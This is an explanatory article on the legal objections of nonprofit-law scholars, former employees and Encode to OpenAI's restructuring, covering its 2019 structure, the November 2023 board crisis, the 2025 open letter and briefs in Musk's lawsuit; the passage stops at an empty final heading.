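# Opposition to OpenAI's restructuring from nonprofit-law scholars and former employees

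## The nonprofit's control of OpenAI and what the November 2023 crisis showed

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, did not want a company answerable to shareholders to be the first to build very powerful artificial intelligence. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit company, which it controlled, to raise money from investors. At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity give up that control. Nonprofit-law scholars, former employees and the advocacy group Encode objected that the charity's directors had a legal duty to its founding aim and could not give up the power to pursue it just because investors preferred a more familiar kind of company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let a revised plan go ahead, on conditions.

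The objectors base their case on how the charity controlled the company and what happened to that control over a few days in November 2023.

### The 2019 structure

The charity is OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware corporation with no shareholders, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) explained that its founders had thought a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue their mission. But donations were too small to fund that mission. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from law professors, former OpenAI employees and others. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions for computing power and staff.

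Its solution was a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners share in the profits but do not run it. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a small company owned by the nonprofit, and investors and employees were limited partners. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the for-profit through OpenAI GP LLC, and investors had no part in that control. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the nonprofit told the US tax authority that it kept control in this way, and that the partnership's terms had to put charitable aims ahead of the other participants' profits.

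Microsoft held a minority share in a subsidiary one level further down. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* by Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz (2024), the same manager company also ran this subsidiary, whose investors accepted a warning to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Each limited partner also agreed to a profit cap, which limited its total returns and sent everything above the limit to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Caps this high would matter only if the company became enormously valuable, and its leaders thought it might. They were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's statement of principles, its Charter, defines as "highly autonomous systems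 that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If they succeeded, most of the gain would go to the nonprofit.

Investors and staff also agreed in writing that the for-profit's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company through which staff held their stakes, likewise opens by stating that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that there may never be a profit.

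Two further rules protected the board. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the for-profit, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. No one outside the board could replace the directors, because the bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California, made the directors the corporation's only members and allowed only members to elect or remove a director.

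### The charitable purpose and the duty to it

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI existed to serve its charitable purpose. A charity's founding documents state this purpose, and the law requires the charity to use its assets for it. OpenAI's critics quote two different versions of the nonprofit's purpose.

The first, the original certificate of incorporation, dates from 8 December 2015. It defines the nonprofit's specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology must benefit the public, and the nonprofit "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning publish it for anyone to use. The certificate also dedicates the nonprofit's property irrevocably to these purposes and rules out "the private gain of any person".

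The current version, which OpenAI filed on 23 April 2020, states the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Chan Loui and Horwitz, Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes the rest of the clause, which lets the nonprofit pursue this aim by, among other things, "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". The earlier pledge to open-source the technology has become a pledge to distribute it for the public benefit, still qualified by "when applicable".

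In March 2024 Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz still quoted the older clause (without the word "funding"), while the open letter of 2025 relies on the newer one. Under the 2015 wording, a nonprofit that parted with its company and paid for AI research could plausibly claim to be fulfilling its founders' stated purpose. The 2020 wording names an outcome, AGI that benefits everyone, and a board in charge of a leading AI developer can influence that outcome in ways a grant-maker cannot. The critics' case for keeping control is therefore stronger under the clause that OpenAI itself chose later.

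A charity's directors must follow its purpose clause because they have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit and not their own. Directors of any corporation have this duty, and in an ordinary company the beneficiaries are, roughly, the shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe the duty to the charitable purpose and through it to the public. The Delaware Supreme Court took a strict view of this duty in *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case on which Not for Private Gain relies heavily, saying that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

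Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, who act on the public's behalf. For OpenAI, they are Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds its charitable assets.

OpenAI later proposed a different legal form for its business, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, which by default does not take priority. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance, but the people the benefit is meant to help cannot. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the PBC as a company that, unlike a conventional corporation, must advance its mission and consider everyone with a stake in it. That description is fair but incomplete, because a duty to consider the mission is weaker than a duty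 to put it above everything else. A PBC can adopt the stronger duty in its certificate of incorporation, as Not for Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter, and the for-profit's operating agreement already contained such a duty.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to quit unless he came back. Four days after the dismissal the directors agreed to his return, and most of those who had voted him out then left the board. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), retells the episode from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. By that account, the first name on the letter was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had earlier complained to the board about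 Altman's management. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman of his dismissal, also signed it. Altman later rejoined the board (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025).

"Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI" (2024) argued that the important question in the crisis was whether the directors had served the charity's purposes, since OpenAI was a set of entities built to carry out those purposes. Aprill, a tax scholar at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, wrote the journal article with Chan Loui and Horwitz, who led a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles. They thought most press coverage was wrong to focus on Altman. They summarised their argument on Columbia Law School's blog on 5 March 2024.

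Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that the directors who removed Altman acted responsibly if they did so because they could no longer supervise him, and so could no longer tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's aims. That seemed to be their worry, and most of them were independent and had no interest in the for-profit. On that view, a fall in the company's value would not by itself show a breach of duty, since the directors did not owe their duty to its investors. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024), three commentators on corporate governance, Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson, treated as an open question whether a board could remain true to such a mission while destroying the company.

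Some evidence on whether the condition holds came out in May 2026, when Murati testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth when he said it, she answered no. This testimony doesn't directly show why the directors dismissed Altman, but she had taken complaints to them beforehand, which makes it more likely that they acted on doubts about supervision.

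The scholars also questioned how much weight the staff revolt deserved. The employees' letter "may have meant more", they suggested, if its signatories had not stood to cash in on a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Outside investors had similar incentives. But under the Aestas agreement, employees' stakes vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. People who left forfeited whatever had not vested, and lost the remainder too unless they signed a release of legal claims within 60 days. Anyone who carried out the threat to leave would therefore have lost money, so the letter may have been more sincere than the scholars allowed. Then again, a mass departure would have reduced the value of everybody's stake, and bringing Altman back was the quickest way to prevent one. The letter is good evidence of what the staff wanted, but not of whether his return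 served the charitable purpose.

### Was the board toothless?

Other observers concluded that the board had no real power, whatever its duties were. In its survey *Artificial Intelligence*, the *Harvard Law Review* attributed Altman's reinstatement to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It took this as a sign that the organisation might already have drifted far from its original commitments. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs* gave a milder account, in which the directors judged that management had strayed from the mission and took corrective action, but did not foresee how much power employees have when they threaten to leave. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote to California's attorney general that the for-profit might now effectively control the nonprofit, and asked for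 an investigation that could lead to the nonprofit's dissolution.

This is a convincing account of those four days. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it had no power to make the engineers stay. The waiver that staff had signed covered their profits and did not oblige them to keep working. The nonprofit also had few resources of its own. Its tax return for 2020 shows 11 employees and net assets of about $21 million.

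The reading is less convincing about the law. Investors had no vote. The directors gave way under pressure, and their successors took over the same powers and the same duty. OpenAI's later conduct suggests that this duty still constrained the board. When the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control, it complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

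Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz had conceded much of the objection. They wrote that even the most careful structure is "for naught" unless directors fulfil their duties, and that protecting the charity against such incentives would be "a heroic task". They argued that regulators must therefore act as a backstop to the board. They foresaw that a reconstituted board might dissolve the nonprofit or rewrite its purposes to suit the business. Either step would typically require notice to regulators, and the existing assets would have to stay in charitable use. They doubted that state and federal agencies with depleted budgets could intervene effectively, but insisted that some public authority had to stay alert.

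An attorney general can contest a transfer of control or a change of purpose, because these take months and leave documents, but it is difficult to see what any official could usefully have done between 17 and 21 November 2023. The scholars' remedy therefore does not restore the board's authority over its chief executive. It does offer protection against a formal surrender of control, which OpenAI proposed next.

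### The plans of 2024 and 2025

By October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and Fortune (2024) reported that some observers thought the company had reached or passed the limits of its structure. The restructuring proposals then changed twice in less than a year.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the for-profit would become a PBC and run the business itself. The nonprofit would lose control but receive shares, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. In February 2025 Chan Loui and Horwitz replied in Bloomberg Law that a charity may abandon its purpose only under narrow conditions that OpenAI probably could not meet. The open letter to the attorneys general followed in April.

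In early May 2025 OpenAI backed away from its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It still wanted a public benefit corporation (PBC), but the nonprofit's board would continue to control it. Fortune (2025) noted that this would set OpenAI apart from other AI developers incorporated as PBCs, including Anthropic. Altman conceded that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company". It was unclear how much control the nonprofit would keep, and the critics argued in their follow-up letter that a controlling shareholder's powers would not be enough to hold the new company to the mission.

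OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, on conditions that the two attorneys general had set. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC.

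## Why the critics said the nonprofit could not give up control

Critics attacked the December 2024 plan on two legal grounds. Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that it would change the nonprofit's charitable purpose, which the law rarely allows. The signers of the April 2025 open letter argued that giving up control would endanger that purpose even if its wording stayed the same. They also took a harder line than the two scholars on whether any payment could make up for the loss of control.

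### The test for changing a charity's purpose

Horwitz was a reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2021), a standard reference with a chapter on changes to a charity's purposes. In their Bloomberg Law article, she and Chan Loui wrote that a board that wants to redirect a charity's assets to a new purpose must typically ask a state court for permission, and the attorney general takes part. The court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court then considers the proposed replacement, which must be as near as possible to the original.

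Lawyers call this doctrine cy pres, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible". It comes from trust law. Brody (2004) explains that courts traditionally try to work out what the donor would have wanted had they known how circumstances would change.

Chan Loui and Horwitz thought OpenAI would probably fail at the first step. Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. A purpose becomes wasteful when a charity has more money than it needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. That left "impracticable", a term they called ill-defined and rarely applied. OpenAI could argue that investors would not provide enough money while the nonprofit stayed in charge. The scholars answered that the nonprofit exists to protect humanity, "not to win the race to achieving AGI", so investors' dislike of its constraints does not make its purpose impracticable. In a later ProMarket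 article, Chan Loui added that some AI experts thought OpenAI could pursue AGI more slowly and thoughtfully, and that the nonprofit structure existed to allow this.

They also doubted that the plan would pass the second step, because programmes in health care, education and science, however much good they did, would have little to do with how AGI turns out.

Chan Loui understood OpenAI to be arguing that only the nonprofit's activities would change, and that it would still benefit humanity, now by spending its share of the profits. She found this argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but thought the purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit depended on its control of the for-profit.

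The 2020 purpose clause gives her less support than she suggests. It does not mention control of a company, although the nonprofit had controlled one for more than a year when OpenAI filed the clause. It also permits "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives", so a nonprofit that sold its control could defend spending the money on AI safety research, though general health and education programmes would be much harder to justify.

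It is also unclear how strictly the test applies, because the nonprofit is a corporation, not a trust. *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations* (Katz 2005) quotes a rule that lets such a charity use its assets for an amended purpose, unless a donor restricted the gift. The Delaware Supreme Court likewise said in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust invokes "far more flexible and adaptable principles". California's courts have been stricter. The open letter quotes one of their decisions, *Holt*, for the rule that charities must use contributions "only for the purposes for which they were received in trust". The scholars' argument is therefore stronger under California law than under Delaware law.

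### Three conditions for separation

Chan Loui and Horwitz did not insist that the nonprofit remain the parent company. They would have accepted a separation on three conditions.

The nonprofit would have to receive fair market value for everything it gave up, including its control and its interest in the enormous future value that OpenAI expected. Part of the payment should be liquid so that the nonprofit could operate. More than half of its directors would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, a stricter rule than OpenAI's own, which counted directors as independent if they held no equity in the company. To stay close to its original purpose, the nonprofit should also monitor, evaluate and report on AI companies, including the new OpenAI.

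Fair value would have been very hard to establish. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in late 2024, Chan Loui mentioned estimates of between $37 billion and $80 billion for the nonprofit's interest, and a premium of perhaps 20% to 40% for control. The profit caps made the calculation harder. Microsoft alone could take about $1 trillion before it reached its limit, so the nonprofit's claim on the remainder might look almost worthless. But the newest investors were trying to have the cap removed, and Chan Loui inferred that they thought profits might one day exceed it. She also passed on a warning from Horwitz, an expert on nonprofit health organisations that had become for-profit companies, that some of the foundations created in those deals were large but in retrospect should have received much more.

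### The open letter of April 2025

*Not for Private Gain* appeared on 23 April 2025 with more than 30 signatories. Ten had worked at OpenAI, among them Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, and the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. Two came from Encode. The law professors who signed included Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard. Three Nobel laureates also signed: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Chan Loui and Horwitz did not sign.

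The signatories based their legal argument on *Oberly*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court said that any action posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. The court added in a footnote that even approval by disinterested directors would not make such a transaction binding. If giving up control threatened the nonprofit's purpose in this way, the board could not fix the problem by approving the change, however carefully it deliberated.

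The facts of *Oberly* were less favourable to this argument. Fred Kirby ran a family foundation whose main asset was stock in Alleghany, a company he also chaired. In 1985 the foundation exchanged its Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Delaware's attorney general challenged the deal and lost. The court agreed that the directors had a conflict of interest, but found the exchange fair. It also said judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of "facially valid decisions made by charitable fiduciaries".

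The court in *Oberly* observed that the Kirby foundation was in the business of holding investments and giving away the profits, so swapping one portfolio for another of similar value did not much affect its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, would have swapped the power to direct an AI developer for a portfolio. *Oberly* therefore gave the attorneys general a good standard to apply, though the signatories would still have had to show that the threat was real.

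The case also explains why the signatories wanted to know which directors had a personal stake in the restructuring. Directors with a conflict must prove that a deal is entirely fair, but if an independent committee approves it, the burden of proof falls on the attorney general.

To show the threat, the signatories listed six safeguards and compared their status before and after the plan.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
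|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Reportedly no |
| A majority of the board must be independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI, once developed, belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default |
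| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it instead | Yes | Unknown |

The first two losses are the most serious, and they follow from the default duties of a PBC's directors. The other four depended on terms that OpenAI had not published, and it could have kept some of those safeguards by contract. The list was awkward for OpenAI because Altman had described every safeguard in the table except the last to Congress in May 2023, when he testified that the company's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission". The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024.

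That was one of 13 questions they wanted the attorneys general to put to OpenAI. The others included whether the board had formally approved investments that depended on the restructuring, whether any director would receive shares, and who could take action if the new company harmed the public. They also asked the attorneys general to stop the plan and preserve the safeguards.

They also wanted a stronger board, because the safeguards "were apparently not enough to prevent management from pushing to remove them". The board would get its own staff and budget, expertise in what the company was doing, regular reports on anything that might conflict with the mission, and prompt answers from management. Most directors would have no direct or indirect interest in the for-profit, and any who had undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision would have to leave. The attorneys general, or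 an independent body they appointed, would oversee the changes.

These demands respond to the board's weakness, which became clear in November 2023. Blocking the restructuring alone would have left the same part-time board overseeing a company valued at $300 billion. But even a well-staffed board would have struggled against a mass resignation, and the signatories proposed nothing that would have prevented one.

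### Does control have a price?

Chan Loui and Horwitz listed payment for lost control among their conditions, but the open letter has a section headed "No sale price can compensate for loss of control". Its signatories thought fair market value was the wrong question because the directors' duty is to advance the nonprofit's purpose, and no sum could put the nonprofit in a comparable position to do so.

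The signatories cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which a charitable trust wanted to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and according to the signatories, the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. A Pennsylvania decision does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and the signatories offered it only as "instructive".

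Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, similarly contrasted the letter with a petition that a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had sent to Bonta two weeks earlier. The coalition focused on getting full value for the charity's assets and wanted independent nonprofits to take them over.

The scholars and the signatories disagreed less than it may appear. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Chan Loui said that the nonprofit mattered because of its place inside the company, and that losing this place would be "pretty hard to compensate". Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that hundreds of billions of dollars in grants might buy less influence over AGI than control did, partly because so few useful projects outside the companies could absorb the money. She agreed, but doubted that the structure could survive so much outside investment.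 She wondered whether the nonprofit might do best to become independent while keeping some voting shares, so that it could still speak up for its original purpose.

So Chan Loui and the signatories valued control in much the same way, but differed over whether the nonprofit could realistically keep it. They largely agreed about the December plan. OpenAI proposed to exchange the nonprofit's economic interest for shares, and put no value on control in its public description of the plan. Chan Loui had heard that the nonprofit's own lawyers accepted that it was due a premium for control, but OpenAI did not announce one.

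The signatories asked readers to imagine a nonprofit that existed to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial, and that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other charitable work. In a May 2015 email proposing what became OpenAI, Altman had himself described a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit".

The comparison works well against the plan OpenAI had announced. Grants for schools and clinics, however generous, would not have given that nonprofit any say over the bomb. The comparison works less well as an argument that no amount of money could make up for losing control. The Manhattan Project was the only American effort to build an atomic weapon, so whoever controlled it controlled the American bomb. OpenAI has several serious competitors, and the signatories acknowledged that it was not the only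 American organisation at the frontier. Its board can decide how OpenAI builds and releases its own models, but cannot stop another company from getting to AGI first. The comparison also depends on the seller spending the proceeds on something unrelated. It is therefore a weak argument against the scholars' version of a separation, in which the nonprofit would use its money to watch over AI companies.

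### OpenAI's reasons for the plan

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed to raise more money. In its December announcement, OpenAI (2024) said that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. Since then, it said, major companies had begun to invest hundreds of billions in AI, and investors who would back OpenAI on that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A PBC could sell them ordinary shares. The nonprofit would also own shares, valued by independent financial advisers, and OpenAI said these would make it "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". OpenAI added that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the for-profit.

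OpenAI did need capital, and Chan Loui agreed with Wiblin that it would have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in 2024 could demand it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years, and up to $20 billion of the $40 billion round of spring 2025 depended on a restructuring by the end of that year.

This explains why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares, but not why the nonprofit had to lose control, since a company can issue ordinary shares and still have a controlling shareholder. The signatories pointed out that OpenAI's complaints about an unfamiliar structure mainly concerned the profit caps, and that it had never explained how the caps related to the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 seemed to prove them right, since it kept the PBC and the ordinary shares but said the nonprofit would stay in charge. The journalist Garrison Lovely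 reports in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) that the finance chief of SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, reacted by saying "nothing has really changed". Perhaps control had never been the obstacle, or perhaps investors expected the new form of control to be too weak to trouble them, which is what the critics came to fear.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company", when the mission ought to guide its decisions on pricing and safety. The signatories added that the nonprofit could do ambitious charitable work while keeping control. It had already made grants of more than $10 million in 2020.

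OpenAI's best argument was that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. The signatories replied that the nonprofit's duty to humanity was the main difference between OpenAI and those companies, and that the plan would remove it. They also listed reasons to doubt that OpenAI was otherwise a safer choice, including reports of shortened safety testing and a broken promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power.

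All of this had happened under the nonprofit's control, so the list also counts against the existing structure. The signatories anticipated this objection in a note, arguing that the answer to a breached commitment is to enforce it. Hedley was blunter, telling Jones (2025) in *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change* that if investors don't like that the mission comes first, "that's too bad".

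The signatories were less convincing about competition from China. They suggested that OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American developer or to the US government. The Charter does provide for helping a rival that is close to AGI. But the board would first have to find a recipient it trusted, and then persuade employees who had threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal to accept the transfer.

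### OpenAI's letter of May 2025

OpenAI's fullest legal reply was its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May, ten days after the company changed its plan. They were responding to the California coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 9 April, rather than to the open letter. The coalition had accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit since 2019 and of violating its federal tax exemption. It asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the assets and transfer them to independent nonprofits. California regulators had insisted on something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies.

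OpenAI's lawyers met three of these points directly:

- **Diverted assets.** They said that the nonprofit's assets consisted mainly of its interests in the for-profit, which it still owned. When it transferred assets to the for-profit in 2019, it had received a stake worth their fair market value, according to an independent valuation.
- **Tax exemption.** A charity may work through a for-profit subsidiary that also benefits employees and investors, they argued, provided it keeps control. They gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company behind the Firefox browser.
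- **Remedies.** The coalition wanted to stop a loss of control that OpenAI no longer planned. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. The lawyers also noted that the health cases rested on a statute that applies only to health facilities.

The reply about remedies is the strongest, because the new plan had removed much of what the coalition objected to. But the reply does not show that the coalition had been wrong. The lawyers called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but as Lovely points out, OpenAI publicly planned to do so when the coalition wrote.

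The lawyers did not respond to the coalition's claim that OpenAI had acted illegally when it dropped its open-source pledge from the purpose clause and kept using assets that donors had given under the old wording. They also declined to discuss the extent of Bonta's authority or whether California or Delaware law applied, although the choice of law could affect how freely a charity may change its purpose.

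The lawyers also did not address the open letter's main concern. They wrote that the PBC would be subject to the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today", but acknowledged in the same passage that its directors must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. The capped-profit's managers, by contrast, had a duty to put the mission first. The power to dismiss directors is valuable, but it doesn't change their legal duties while they are in office. The lawyers did not mention *Oberly* or the promise to help a safer rival. They wrote that the nonprofit would have "access to" the PBC's technology, which suggests that the PBC would own it.

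OpenAI's lawyers said the coalition's positions echoed those of competitors who would gain from OpenAI's downfall, and they repeatedly brought up Musk. The open letter's organisers told Lovely that no signatory worked for a competitor and that they had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. Some of the former employees had nevertheless supported Musk's side in court with a brief. When OpenAI's lawyers defended the 2019 structure to Bonta, they quoted the brief's description of it as a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its mission.

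## The briefs filed in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in 2018 and launched a competing company, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in Oakland, California, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. He then asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from restructuring until a trial.

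Musk's most important claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to that purpose. He argued that he gave to OpenAI on the terms that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

Encode and a group of twelve former OpenAI employees each asked to file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. They had no part in the dispute over Musk's donations, but asked to file because his motion had put the restructuring before a judge who could stop it.

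### Encode's brief

Encode is a youth-led organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) on 27 December, just after OpenAI published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Encode supported Musk's request to block the restructuring and took no position on the rest of his motion.

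A federal judge considers four things before granting a preliminary injunction: whether the person asking is likely to win at trial, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more from the decision, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Encode addressed the public interest, noting that Altman had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and citing a survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. This evidence shows that the public cares about AI safety, but not that a charity would develop AI more safely than a company.

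Encode compared the duties of a charity's directors with those of a public benefit corporation's directors. It quoted *Oberly* on a charity's "special duty", and *Gassis v. Corkery*, a 2014 Delaware decision that read *Oberly* to mean that a charity's board owes fiduciary duties to its beneficiaries. OpenAI had identified those beneficiaries when it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Under Delaware's statute, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because those people stand to gain from its public benefit. Encode concluded that OpenAI's duty to humanity would "evaporate" under the restructuring.

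That was a slight exaggeration. The nonprofit's directors would still have owed their duty to its purpose, though they would no longer have run the company.

Encode also described two safeguards that the restructuring would put at risk. The first was the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally do this. The second was the board's power over equity. Altman wrote in a text message in October 2022 that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The message is the most useful evidence in the brief, because it shows that OpenAI's chief executive understood investors' stakes to depend on the board's judgement about safety. Ordinary shareholders would not expect a board to have such a power. OpenAI itself had published the message two weeks before the brief, in a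 post arguing that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company too.

Encode's last argument was that control of OpenAI was itself a charitable asset, and a "priceless" one. The open letter of April 2025 later reached the same conclusion from the directors' legal duty, but Encode reasoned from OpenAI's own forecasts. OpenAI had warned investors that nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both statements are true, no payment can make up for losing control of how AGI is built. Like the Manhattan Project comparison, this argument is weaker if several companies develop AGI.

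Two prominent AI researchers supported the brief in a press release from Encode (2024). Geoffrey Hinton said that letting OpenAI drop its commitments when they became inconvenient would send a bad message to others in the field. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the nonprofit's board would be "giving up its own reason for existing". The release also named Rose Chan Loui as an expert who could explain the legal issues to journalists.

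### The ruling on the injunction

Gonzalez Rogers accepted briefs from Encode and Delaware's attorney general, but she denied the injunction on 4 March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up". Musk relied mainly on early emails in which Altman and Brockman had reassured him about OpenAI's charitable motives. She found these highly suggestive, but there was also evidence that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

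Her other comments were more encouraging for the critics. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) quotes her as agreeing that "significant and irreparable harm is incurred" when a nonprofit uses the public's money to become a for-profit. She thought the issue important enough to offer a fast trial on the charitable-trust claim that autumn, although the whole case might not have been ready until 2027 or 2028.

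Some opponents of the restructuring went too far in taking this as a sign that the judge considered it unlawful. She wrote that the other three parts of the test, including the public interest, depended on the first. Preventing a breach would serve the public if Musk's gifts had created a trust, but otherwise there was nothing to breach. The judge would therefore reach Encode's argument about the public interest only after Musk had won on the question of the trust, and Encode's brief could not help show what Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015.

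### Who may sue over a charity's purpose

OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing, the right to bring this kind of claim, whatever its merits. The issue matters beyond his case because it determines who, besides an attorney general, can sue to hold a charity to its purpose.

In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers set out the law on who may sue to enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964, only the attorney general could do so in California. That year, in *Holt*, the state's supreme court allowed suits by anyone with a "sufficient special interest", such as a trustee, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. Since 2012,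 the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, has included the settlor, the person whose gift creates the trust, among those who may sue.

On this basis she found in March 2025 that Musk could sue as a settlor, and she confirmed this in January 2026. OpenAI objected that much of his money had come through donor-advised funds, accounts whose administrators legally own the money donors pay in. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she held he still had standing despite using an intermediary.

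Encode would have had little chance of passing this test. The court in *Holt* wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by members of the public, and an advocacy group that speaks for the public closely resembles the plaintiffs the court was concerned about. The former employees had a closer connection to OpenAI, but working for a charity's subsidiary is neither funding the charity nor running it. Amicus briefs were probably the best access to the court that either group could get.

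The rules on standing also made Musk's case somewhat different from the critics'. He had to show that his own gifts carried binding terms, whereas the scholars and the signatories of the open letter relied on the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and the directors' duty to the purpose stated in it. Both exist regardless of what Musk and Altman wrote to each other, and an attorney general could enforce the duty without proving anything about Musk's donations.

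### The former employees' brief

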